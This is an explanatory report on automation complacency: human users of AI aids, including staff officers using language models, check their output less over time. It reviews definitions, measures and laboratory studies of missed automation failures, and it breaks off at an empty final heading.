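# Automation complacency and the loss of trained checking during long use of AI aids

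## What automation complacency is and how it is measured

Automation complacency means checking or monitoring an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that people miss its failures or catch them late. Much of the early research was on airline pilots, who had begun monitoring tasks they used to do by hand. The same concern now applies to language models, programs that write text in response to a request, because they are right often enough that checking their output can seem a waste of time.

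In an invented example, a captain in a brigade's intelligence section uses a language model to summarise reports from patrols and drones. She was trained to check every grid reference (the figures that give a position on a military map) and every cited source against the original report. She does this for the first weeks and finds no errors. By the end of the third month, she opens an original only when a summary looks odd, and uses the time saved to prepare her commander's briefings. The model then writes 427 instead of 472 in a grid reference, which places an enemy gun four and a half kilometres from its reported position. Because the summary doesn't look odd, she passes it on without opening the original.

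The members of a military staff, such as this captain's, collect and analyse reports for a commander, estimate what is feasible, recommend options, write the orders and follow their execution. Language models have begun to do some of the reading and drafting. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie served on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, they describe one tool that pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order, and another that turned a twenty-minute spoken plan into a draft brigade order within half an hour. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that the brigade also ran more than 25,000 battlefield reports through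 AI in ten days. His staff did not let the models devise courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, though he thought AI could help to test them. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a further step at the Army's Command and General Staff College, where instructors set two students with AI agents against a conventional student staff of fourteen.

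### From a state of mind to a rate of checking

The older aviation definitions describe an attitude. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from flight crews, describes complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). In 1981, Earl Wiener, a psychologist who studied cockpits, described it as a state of low suspicion. Nobody can observe suspicion directly, and neither definition specifies how much of it a pilot should have.

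Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey moved the emphasis to behaviour in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that most definitions share three features, which Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues restate in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019): a person monitors an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than some optimal or normative rate, and performance suffers as a result. The captain clearly meets the first and third. We can't tell whether she meets the second, because any standard of optimal checking has to weigh how often the model errs against how much effort a check takes, and the case leaves out both.

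Merritt and colleagues call it somewhat circular to infer complacency from a missed error alone, because the miss is then the only evidence for the complacency that is supposed to explain it. Even an officer who checks at a sensible rate will sometimes miss an error.

Merritt and colleagues explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the automated one to those that nobody else will do. On this account, complacency need not involve laziness or even much trust in the automation, and having to give the captain's briefings would be enough to cause it.

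### Automation bias, tired watchkeepers and lost skills

Automation bias means using an aid's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Researchers traditionally studied complacency in people who supervise a running system, such as an autopilot, and automation bias in people who take advice before a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They are hard to separate when the aid is a language model. When the captain doesn't open the original report, she has stopped monitoring the model and has also used its summary in place of her own reading.

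Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice from the aid. The three captains at Fort Polk saw drafts with wrong unit designations, invented names for control measures and march times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. An officer who copied one of those times into an order would commit this error. The captains credit their section chiefs with catching such mistakes, but they give no count, and their account could not include mistakes that nobody caught. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose an officer asks a model to list the conflicts in a movement plan, the list leaves out two battalions due on the same road at the same hour, and the officer does not notice the conflict either. Comparing each line of the output with its source will expose the wrong march time but not the missing conflict. The officer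 can find that only by reading the plan itself, which is the work the model was meant to save.

Complacency also differs from the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during a long watch, which can occur without an automated aid. Norman Mackworth measured the decrement in 1948, and in a standard test named after him, people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

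The captain's decline took three months, and she presumably slept during that time, so a single long stretch of work probably doesn't explain it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* similarly distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, the drop in detection that comes with time on task in any long watch. It attributes complacency to working with highly reliable systems, whose operators underestimate the chance of an error. The causes may overlap, however. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe a continuing dispute over what causes the vigilance decrement, with some theorists blaming depleted attention and others a running judgement that the task is no longer worth the effort. If the second group is right, a bored watchkeeper and a complacent officer have something in common, though rest should still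 help the watchkeeper more.

Loss of skill is a different problem from complacency, and it shows when the aid is absent. An officer could check every summary and still have become worse at spotting errors. In this report, the checking rate is the share of an aid's outputs that a user verifies, and the catch rate is the share of errors in verified outputs that the user finds. Complacency lowers the checking rate, while loss of skill lowers the catch rate.

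The evidence for skill loss comes mostly from medicine and is mixed. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found one study with direct evidence, by Budzyń and colleagues, who followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced an AI aid to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study compared the same doctors before and after, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. A later prospective trial of 5,013 colonoscopies, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant change in unaided detection after doctors had used such an aid. The trial included only thirteen doctors, so it doesn't settle the question, but it makes the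 Polish result seem less likely to apply generally.

### Four kinds of measure

The most direct measure of automation complacency is how many of an aid's failures people detect. Experimenters make the aid fail at chosen moments and record how many failures each person reports and how quickly, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh did in a 1993 experiment with an aid of either constant or varying reliability. Outside a laboratory, nobody knows how many failures occurred unless someone deliberately adds known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the work. The measure is also harder to use when an aid rarely fails, because there are few failures to detect.

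A count of detections also mixes up different reasons for missing things, as *Beyond detection rate* (2025) argues. Signal detection theory separates two of them. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell a wrong output from a right one. The other is the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before raising a flag. The usual index of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

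where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Say an officer at first flags 90 per cent of the wrong summaries and, mistakenly, 27 per cent of the correct ones. Later she flags 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Her detection rate has dropped by a third, yet d′ is about 1.9 both times: she can tell good from bad as well as before and has only become more reluctant to object. Klein and Feltmate point to a further possibility, which matters more for complacency. A person who stops attending for part of the time produces fewer detections and fewer false alarms together, and in the figures this is difficult to tell from a more cautious criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

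Researchers can measure checking more directly by recording what a person looks up before accepting the aid's output. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the behavioural measures of trust. Some experimenters add a penalty to each check, such as a thirty-second delay, to imitate the time and effort of verifying in real work. This measure works even while the aid makes no mistakes. Office software can log something similar, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same.

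A user can open a source without comparing it with the summary. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users of AI agents said they could stay busy in a long exchange without reasoning about its content. One said they did not care what the AI was putting out so long as the end goal was met. An activity log would show that person as engaged, and it would miss an officer who checks a grid reference against the paper map on the wall.

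Eye-tracking avoids part of this problem. In studies that Merritt and colleagues review, operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the display of the automated process. Other experimenters then moved that display to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it, and complacency persisted. So people can look at the right spot without paying attention to it, and a reader can look at a grid reference without comparing it with anything.

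Ratings are the easiest measure of complacency to collect, but the weakest. Some questionnaires measure how far a person trusts a particular system, while others try to measure a general tendency to complacency. The best known of these, from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, has people agree or disagree with statements such as one about saving time at a cash machine. Gawron describes a test of it on 40 students over two 40-minute sessions, in which high scorers did worse at both monitoring an automated system and a manual tracking task. The tracking result suggests that the scale measures something broader than complacency. Merritt and colleagues wrote newer items about monitoring under heavy workload and tried them on 475 people online. Answers correlated at 0.42 in absolute value with how often respondents said they would monitor a system in imagined situations, but both measures were self-reported.

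Kohn and colleagues report that trust ratings do not consistently match what people do. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a study of people working with a language-model planning tool, average trust rose from 3.6 before the task to 5.5 during it on a seven-point scale. Participants said they had a strong habit of verification, but researchers observed them checking intermediate results less often in the second half of the session. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) deals with this mismatch by measuring error detection, agreement and trust separately. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people check chatbots out of routine, regardless of how they feel about them, which may help explain the mismatch. If so, a trust score, whether high or low, would be of little use in predicting how much someone checks.

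### Why a falling checking rate does not prove complacency

Of all these measures the checking rate is the one an organisation can most easily follow for months, and it is easy to misread. If the checks fall at random across the outputs, then

errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − checking rate × catch rate).

Suppose a model produces 1,000 grid references a month and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. An officer who checks them all and catches nine errors in ten lets 2 through. If she checks only 30 per cent, about 15 get through. But if a better model has meanwhile cut the error rate to 0.2 per cent, the same drop in checking lets through only about 1.5 a month, fewer than the 2 she missed when she checked all of the old model's references.

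Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. This may be calibrated reliance, which means relying on an aid where it is dependable and checking it where it is not. But they also reported that checking seemed less worthwhile after the AI had repeatedly succeeded, and some had not noticed at the time that they were checking less. Since both good judgement and complacency can reduce checking, a decline alone does not show which one caused it.

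Workload and tiredness can also reduce checking. Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may accept an aid's output by default because they have no attention to spare, whether or not they trust it much. In the planning-tool study, trust rose, participants grew tired and checking fell, all within one session, so it is unclear how much of the decline in checking was due to fatigue. A second session after a night's rest would have helped to separate the effects of trust and fatigue.

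The useful record for the invented captain would be a list of what she stopped checking. If she still opens the original report for every enemy gun but not for road conditions, her lower rate of checking may be sensible. If she now skips the original reports for both alike, and is neither overloaded nor exhausted, complacency becomes the more likely explanation.

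## Laboratory evidence that people miss the failures of steady automation

An officer may check less because of good judgement, tiredness or a heavy workload. Laboratory experiments can separate these reasons better than office records can, because the experimenter decides when the aid fails and what other work people have to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance, and much of the later research builds on its experiment.

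### Three tasks at once

Participants used a simplified flight simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks side by side on the screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window. They kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and the pumps occasionally failed. They also had to watch four temperature and pressure gauges and respond when a pointer moved off centre. In the main experiment, participants always did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while the computer handled the gauges imperfectly.

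*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be this main experiment, which had 24 participants. When the automation caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on even though the pointer had shifted, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key before the computer reset the gauge anyway. A correct key press brought the pointer straight back to the centre, but a participant who missed a failure might well never learn that it had happened.

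Sixteen malfunctions occurred in each ten-minute block. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of them in every block, a reliability of 87.5 per cent, and left two for the person to catch. For others, it caught nine (56.25 per cent) and left seven. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions.

The instructions affect how to interpret the results. Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, giving each task equal attention, and detected malfunctions at similar, high rates. The experimenters then told them that the computer would take over the gauges and that they should concentrate on the tracking and the fuel. The experimenters also warned that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and deal with anything it missed.

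### What constant reliability did

Later reviews usually report that people whose automation had constant reliability detected an average of 33 per cent of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected 82 per cent. Both groups had the same instructions and gauges, and neither sacrificed accuracy for speed.

In the first ten-minute block, the difference between the groups was too small to be statistically significant. It was significant in each of the next eleven blocks, and it grew, largely because people with varying automation improved. They were detecting more than 80 per cent of malfunctions after the fourth block, while those with constant automation stayed at a low level. Unlike the invented captain, who checked diligently for weeks and then slackened, people with constant automation did much worse almost as soon as the computer took over, although they had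 detected malfunctions well during manual practice. They did not recover while the automation was running.

The experimenters then switched the automation off for the last twenty minutes, which left participants to detect all sixteen malfunctions in each block themselves. Those who had worked with constant automation improved but still did not do as well as the others. A hundred minutes of steady automation had apparently affected how they watched the gauges even after it was switched off. The experiment ended there, so it did not measure how long this effect would have lasted.

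Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well people detected the failures of constant automation, whether it caught 87.5 per cent of malfunctions or 56.25 per cent. They called this somewhat surprising; one might expect people to watch a poor aid more closely than a good one. The comparison also helps to rule out the explanation that people with varying automation did better because they had more failures to practise on. Over the first ten blocks, people with varying automation met 45 failures each, while those with constantly poor automation met 70 and still detected a smaller share.

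But finding no significant difference between the two levels is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter. With 24 participants in total, each constant level had perhaps six people. At the higher level, each person had only two failures to catch per block, so missing one halved their score for that block. Later work suggests that the level does matter. A 1993 experiment that Merritt and colleagues review varied reliability and found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people working manually. The 24-participant study is therefore better evidence about the effect of constant reliability than evidence that 56 and 87 per cent are equivalent.

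The experimenters had predicted that constancy would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that people form when they first encounter something and that each similar encounter reinforces. Someone whose automation behaves the same way in every block has no reason to revise that view, whereas automation that keeps getting better and worse gives people reason to keep reconsidering it. This explanation fits the data, but the experiment measured detections, not what people believed about the automation. People with varying automation may instead have learned a useful habit in the blocks where it performed badly and carried it into the blocks where it performed well.

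In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants monitor only the gauges, with no tracking or fuel management. Participants detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. The shifted pointers were therefore easy enough to see, and constant reliability did not by itself make people stop looking. People missed failures in the first experiment, when they also had the other tasks to do.

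### Automation that fails only once

An aid that misses two malfunctions every ten minutes is not very reliable, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the situation more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. Fewer people caught the failure when it came late. Complacency could explain this, because those people had watched the automation work correctly for longer. The vigilance decrement could also explain it, because they had been at the screen for longer, and one session cannot separate the two.

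In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand over three sessions while monitoring several displays for failures. Participants monitored less well as they gained experience with the system. If they rested between sessions, tiredness is a less likely explanation for this decline than for one within half an hour. Monitoring was also worse when the system was more reliable, which is further reason to doubt the 1993 experiment's null result on reliability levels.

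The difficulty of the monitoring task also had a large effect. In his dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, which appears to report the same two studies, Bailey (2004) found that people did worse on displays that demanded more thought, and that their performance on these kept declining with experience. People who reported more trust in automation, more confidence in it and more frequent use of it were also poorer monitors overall. This last result is a correlation, and people who were poor monitors for some other reason may have noticed fewer failures and so had less reason to distrust the automation.

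A more recent experiment gives some support to this second reading. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for forty minutes. The automation made two mistakes. It missed one item it should have flagged and raised one false alarm. Only 34 per cent of participants caught the miss, while 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not, because the automation seemed to them to have made no mistakes.

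Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) also found a large difference between the two kinds of mistake. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, they gave 96 people several automated displays with reliabilities of 70, 85 and 95 per cent. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm directs a person to something they can examine, whereas a miss gives no prompt, so the person has to be searching already to notice it. In the terms of the previous section, commission errors are easier to avoid than omission errors.

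In the 2019 experiment, participants detected failures about as well on the 70 per cent reliable display as on the 95 per cent one, and they spread their gaze about evenly over the displays. They apparently treated the set as a single system with one level of reliability. This divided their attention poorly, since the worst display failed six times as often as the best. The result also complicates the evidence on reliability levels, because Bailey and Scerbo found a clear effect of level and the 2019 experiment found hardly any across the displays one person monitored. Perhaps people adjust to how reliable a whole system seems but don't track the reliability of each part.

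In 2004 Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the 1993 design and added eye-tracking. They again found that people were poor at catching the failures of steadily reliable automation. People did better when they had information about the conditions in which the automation was likely to fail.

### Where the attention goes

The attention account from the previous section is the usual explanation for these results. Tracking a target goes wrong within seconds if nobody steers, whereas the automated gauges rarely go wrong, and the computer usually corrects them when they do. According to this account, people miss failures because they put most of their effort into tracking, which works well most of the time.

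A separate experiment in the Navy report shows a benefit of automation. The experimenters automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and compared people's performance on the other two. Gauge monitoring and tracking both improved when the computer took over another task. The gain in monitoring shrank with practice, and people showed no lasting loss when they took the automated task back. But they supervised the automated task only loosely. The experimenters had built small deviations into it, and participants later reported noticing 50 per cent of those in tracking, 40 per cent in the gauges and 25 per cent in fuel management.

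Two other results support the account. In the 1993 paper, the effect disappeared when the gauges were the only task, so it seems to require competition for attention. In the 2019 study of several displays, people detected fewer failures when their workload was high.

The Navy report's own data raise a problem for this account, though. There were no significant differences on the tracking or fuel task between people with constant automation and people with varying automation. If the constant group had neglected the gauges to put more effort into those two tasks, it should have done better at them. The small sample may have hidden a modest gain, or people may have had attention to spare and not used it on the gauges. In the second case, a lighter workload might not restore checking, because people might not use the freed time to check.

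The experimenters had also told everyone to concentrate on tracking and fuel, so participants who gave the gauges less attention were partly following instructions. This cannot explain the gap between constant and varying automation, since both groups got the same instructions, but it may explain why participants with constant automation detected only a third of the failures. Staff officers get a similar message whenever a commander introduces an aid to free them for other work.

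Eye movements show more directly where people's attention goes. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave air traffic controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on course to come too close. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers who also missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who found it. In the near-perfect automation study, the people who detected the failures had looked at the central feed longer and more often than those who missed them. Both results suggest that people often miss failures because they are looking elsewhere.

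But looking at the gauges is not enough to catch failures, as the experiments with a centred display suggested. In 1997 Jacqueline Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking window, and people steering the target still missed the automation's failures. If this carries over to documents, putting the source text next to a model's summary would make checking quicker but wouldn't ensure that people check.

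The account also does not require people to think highly of the automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 active-duty military aviators a later version of the same battery of tasks and let them choose when to switch the automation on. Their answers to two trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over tracking and fuel management than the other tasks, and more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. Using it raised their scores but did not make the work feel lighter, as would be expected if they spent the freed effort on the other tasks. The study did not measure how many failures the aviators missed, and 17 people is too few to rule out a modest effect of trust. Still, it suggests that much of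 the reliance people tend to attribute to trust is due to the demands of the moment.

### The experiment in which people kept watching

Not every experiment has found that an aid makes people worse at catching what it misses. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) designed a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, to show the complacency they expected, but they mostly did not find it.

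Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours, with sixteen aircraft moving along two flight paths. They had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant repeatedly comparing the numbers beside the aircraft. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs in the session, one in the first half hour and one near the end. It was therefore about 92 per cent reliable, somewhat better than the best automation in the 1993 experiment.

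Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts that it missed (two for each of twenty students), and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. In both groups, all the conflicts that students missed came in the last half hour, so the aided students caught 15 of their 20 late conflicts and the unaided students caught 16. The two groups also rated their own effort, attention, tiredness and boredom similarly.

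The aid slowed students only at its first failure, when those who had it took 28 seconds on average to notice the conflict, against 14 seconds for those without it. Some students with the aid took far longer than the rest. At the second failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, too close to count as different. The experimenters had predicted the reverse, that reliance would build up over the session. The result looks more like a first-failure effect, in which people are slower to notice an aid's first failure than later ones.

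The most likely reason for the null result is that the students had only the radar screen to watch. They had a few procedures to carry out when they found a conflict, but no second task that would go wrong if they ignored it. Four years later, people in the single-task part of the 1993 paper also caught failures well. Two laboratories found this using different tasks, which is good evidence that competing work matters.

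Thackray and Touchstone offered a different explanation. They had told the aided students that an important part of their job was to back up the automation, and students in their experiments generally took such roles seriously. The participants in the Navy report were also told they must supervise the automation, but they were told at the same time to concentrate on something else. Both explanations could be true, but neither experiment varied the instructions, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

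A third difference is the time people had to notice a failure. They had 90 seconds to detect a conflict on the radar screen, but only ten to detect a shifted pointer in the 1993 experiment. A person who looked every half minute would catch most of the conflicts and miss most of the pointers. Infrequent checking could therefore lower detection rates much less in the radar study than in the gauge study, and the doubled detection time at the first failure suggests that checking did slacken somewhat. A staff officer has to catch a model's mistake before somebody acts on it, which may allow a minute for a target location and a day for a supply estimate.

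### Pilots and controllers

Most of these participants were students or other volunteers with minutes of training. Professionals might do better, since they know what a failure looks like and understand its consequences.

Metzger and Parasuraman studied fully qualified, experienced air traffic controllers. When the conflict aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When the aid was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Their expertise evidently did not keep them from depending on the aid. The comparison is demanding because the baseline is controllers' ordinary manual performance rather than that of an ideal observer.

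Merritt and colleagues likewise report that studies have found complacency in experts as well as novices. There is better evidence that expertise does not remove the effect than that it reduces it, though both are often claimed. A reduction is plausible, because a practised controller needs less attention for the manual tasks and has more left over for the aid. But Metzger and Parasuraman tested no novices, and comparing a qualified controller's score on a radar task with a student's score on gauges cannot show how much training helps.

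Professional experience could also work the other way. An expert has usually spent longer with reliable equipment than any student has, and in Bailey and Scerbo's experiments longer experience with the system was associated with poorer monitoring. Expertise in a job is different from experience with a particular aid, but a staff officer who uses the same model every day gains both.

### Short sessions, frequent failures and gauges

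Failures were frequent in these experiments. Automation with a constant reliability of 87.5 per cent left the participant twelve failures an hour to catch, and even the near-perfect system made two mistakes in forty minutes. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* mentions operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours of use. If people become less watchful as failures become rarer, as most of the evidence suggests, then the experiments probably understate the problem for such systems. Language models fail at a rate closer to that in the experiments. The model in the earlier example, which gets 2 per cent of its 1,000 monthly grid references wrong, makes twenty mistakes a month, far fewer than the gauges produced but vastly more than an airliner's flight controls.

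The material people monitored is a more serious limitation. They could see at a glance whether a pointer was in the centre, but to find a wrong figure in a summary, a reader has to open another document, find the passage and compare. The radar task is closer to this, because people could see a conflict only by comparing altitudes. Students without an aid took about 20 seconds to find such conflicts in the first hour and 30 in the second, yet they spotted an obvious fault, three Xs in place of an altitude, about as quickly at the end as at the start. This decline came from long monitoring, not from reliance on an aid, but it suggests that people first get worse at finding errors that take work to see, such as a wrong number in a plausible sentence.

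The experiments were also too short to show whether people who use an aid for months keep getting worse, level off, or learn from the mistakes that eventually come to light. The 1993 experiment and the radar study each lasted two hours, and the study of near-perfect automation lasted forty minutes. Thackray and Touchstone thought that definitive answers might well require lengthy field studies, in which researchers introduce infrequent errors into real work or a highly realistic simulation of it.

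## How correct answers lead to less checking

How much users check an aid over months depends partly on what they learn from each output they accept. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, proposed that this learning runs through two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises users' trust in the aid, so they put less effort into checking it. When the aid is reliable, most of the skipped checks would have found no errors, so skipping them does no harm and users skip more. In the negative loop, users notice that the aid has failed, trust it less and check more.

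Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger than the positive one, because earlier studies had found that a single failure could reduce trust considerably. But a failure can set off the negative loop only if the user notices it. If the user misses it, the output looks like one more correct answer. This seems to have happened in the experiment with near-perfect automation, where trust rose among the people who missed its mistakes.

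The invented captain's first weeks would have reinforced the positive loop. Every original report she opened agreed with the summary, so each check took a few minutes and changed nothing. When she first skipped a check, she saved those minutes and saw nothing go wrong.

### Learned carelessness

People tend to neglect a safety precaution if skipping it has an immediate advantage, such as saving time. They start to do so after they have taken the precaution several times and no hazard has appeared. Each omission that does no harm then makes the next one more likely. Psychologists call this learned carelessness, a theory that Lüdtke, Osterloh and colleagues (2010) take from Frey and Schulz-Hardt in *Cognitive Modelling of Pilot Errors and Error Recovery in Flight Management Tasks*.

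Lüdtke and colleagues built the theory into a simulated pilot, a program that follows flight procedures in a simulator. To change its route, the program sends the new route to air traffic control and waits for a reply. It should then check whether the controllers have altered the route's altitudes before activating it, but the controllers hardly ever altered anything. After the tenth repetition, the program merged two of its rules into a shorter one that skipped this check and stored "no changes" in memory. It first used the shorter rule on the eleventh repetition.

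In a later flight, a fuel pump failed and the aircraft had to descend to 10,000 feet. The controllers then sent a more direct route with an altitude of 11,000 feet. The simulated pilot activated it without looking, and the aircraft climbed again until routine monitoring revealed the mistake. In another version, the experimenters made the simulated pilot work through every step deliberately after the pump failed, and it caught the wrong altitude.

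These runs were predictions that Lüdtke and colleagues had not yet compared with the behaviour of human pilots. The tenth repetition is a property of the program and can't be used to estimate how many repetitions a person needs. The simulation is useful because it shows one way a check could disappear without anybody deciding to take a risk. The program put an expectation where an observation should have gone, and later steps treated it as an observation.

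### The test with a simulated spacecraft

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the two loops on people in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and the study reappears as the second experiment of the 2012 paper. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A red alarm then came on, and the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid proposed a diagnosis and, if the student confirmed it, carried out the repair.

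To verify a diagnosis, students had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for only ten seconds. The computer logged the clicks, so the experimenters could calculate what share of the necessary readings each student had opened. Students also had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute, so checking took time away from their other work, as it had in the 1993 experiment with the gauges.

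The students spent about four hours of the first day learning to diagnose faults without the aid, and had to pass a test on the second day. When the experimenters introduced the aid, they said it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned the students always to cross-check its diagnoses. In a short practice trial, the aid made no mistakes.

The experimenters then divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups received five correct diagnoses in half an hour, followed by a wrong one. The other two received twenty correct diagnoses over two hours before the wrong one. One group in each pair also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Anyone who accepted that early diagnosis would soon have found out it was wrong, because a wrong repair left the alarm red and the student had to control the system by hand. All the students expected five half-hour blocks, so nobody could tell that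 the last fault was coming.

Trust changed as predicted. In the two-hour group with no early failure, it started high and rose over the first three blocks, then dropped slightly below its starting level when the aid finally failed. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply at once and recovered slowly. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for that mistake. A second failure at the end reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

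An early failure also increased checking. In the two-hour groups, students who had experienced one opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 per cent for the other students, a statistically significant difference. Even when the average is 92 per cent, a few people can be checking much less than the rest.

The clearest result was the number of students in each group who accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, and so made a commission error:

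| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

The gap between 20.4 and 4.5 per cent is a first-failure effect. The 1989 radar study showed signs of one, but its first failure came early in the session and its second near the end, when everybody was slower. Reichenbach and colleagues compared a first and a second failure at the same point in the session, so tiredness cannot explain their result.

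This result rests on only eleven errors. If an early failure made no difference, an exact test would give a gap at least this large just under 5 per cent of the time, and a different decision by one student could have pushed that figure above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The effect also comes almost entirely from the half-hour groups, where there were six errors without an early failure and none with one. After twenty correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two. The protection from an early failure may therefore fade as correct answers accumulate, but these counts are too small to establish that.

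### Twenty correct answers did no more harm than five

If correct answers make people careless, more students should have accepted the wrong diagnosis after twenty correct ones than after five, but five students did so after the long run and six after the short one. The fairest test is among students who had never seen the aid fail, and their error rate was lower after the long run (13.6 per cent) than after the short one (27.3 per cent). The share of necessary readings that students opened also did not fall significantly from one block to the next. The experiment supports the negative loop well. For the positive loop, it shows that correct answers raised trust, but not that higher trust reduced checking.

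The small size of the groups is one reason for caution. If a long run of correct answers doubled the error rate, from 14 to 27 per cent, an experiment with 22 students in each group would detect this at most about one time in five. The actual results are compatible with anything from 37 percentage points fewer errors after the long run to about 10 points more. They are evidence against a very large increase over two hours, but not against a modest one.

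The long run was also short by office standards, since a staff officer could receive twenty correct summaries in a morning. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that effects that normally develop over months and years had to develop within a couple of hours in their laboratory, and that it is hard to say how this changed the strength of the effects. The students had also just finished training that warned them to cross-check everything, and they began by checking more than people in many offices do, so two hours may not have been long enough to reduce their checking.

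Another possibility is that the length of the run matters less than whether the user has ever seen the aid fail. The figures fit this explanation well. Students who saw no early failure checked somewhat less throughout, and they were more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis whether it came after half an hour or after two hours. If this explanation is right, users check more when failure seems like a real possibility, and seeing one failure is enough to make it seem so. The captain would then be at risk from her first week, and her risk would not grow much by the third month unless something else changed.

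This experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would give people runs of twenty, two hundred and two thousand correct answers, with and without an early failure. If repetition reduces checking, the differences between the groups should grow over time. If checking depends instead on whether people have seen a failure, most of the difference should appear at the start and persist.

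An early failure may also have helped the students recognise later ones, because they had already seen how a wrong diagnosis looked against the readings. The experimenters did not separate this from the effect on willingness to check. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, suggests that the lesson can be quite specific. Among its 24 participants, those who had experienced missed alarms in training became more careful about the alarms than those who had only been told they might occur, but no more careful about the aid's diagnoses.

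### Does checking depend on trust?

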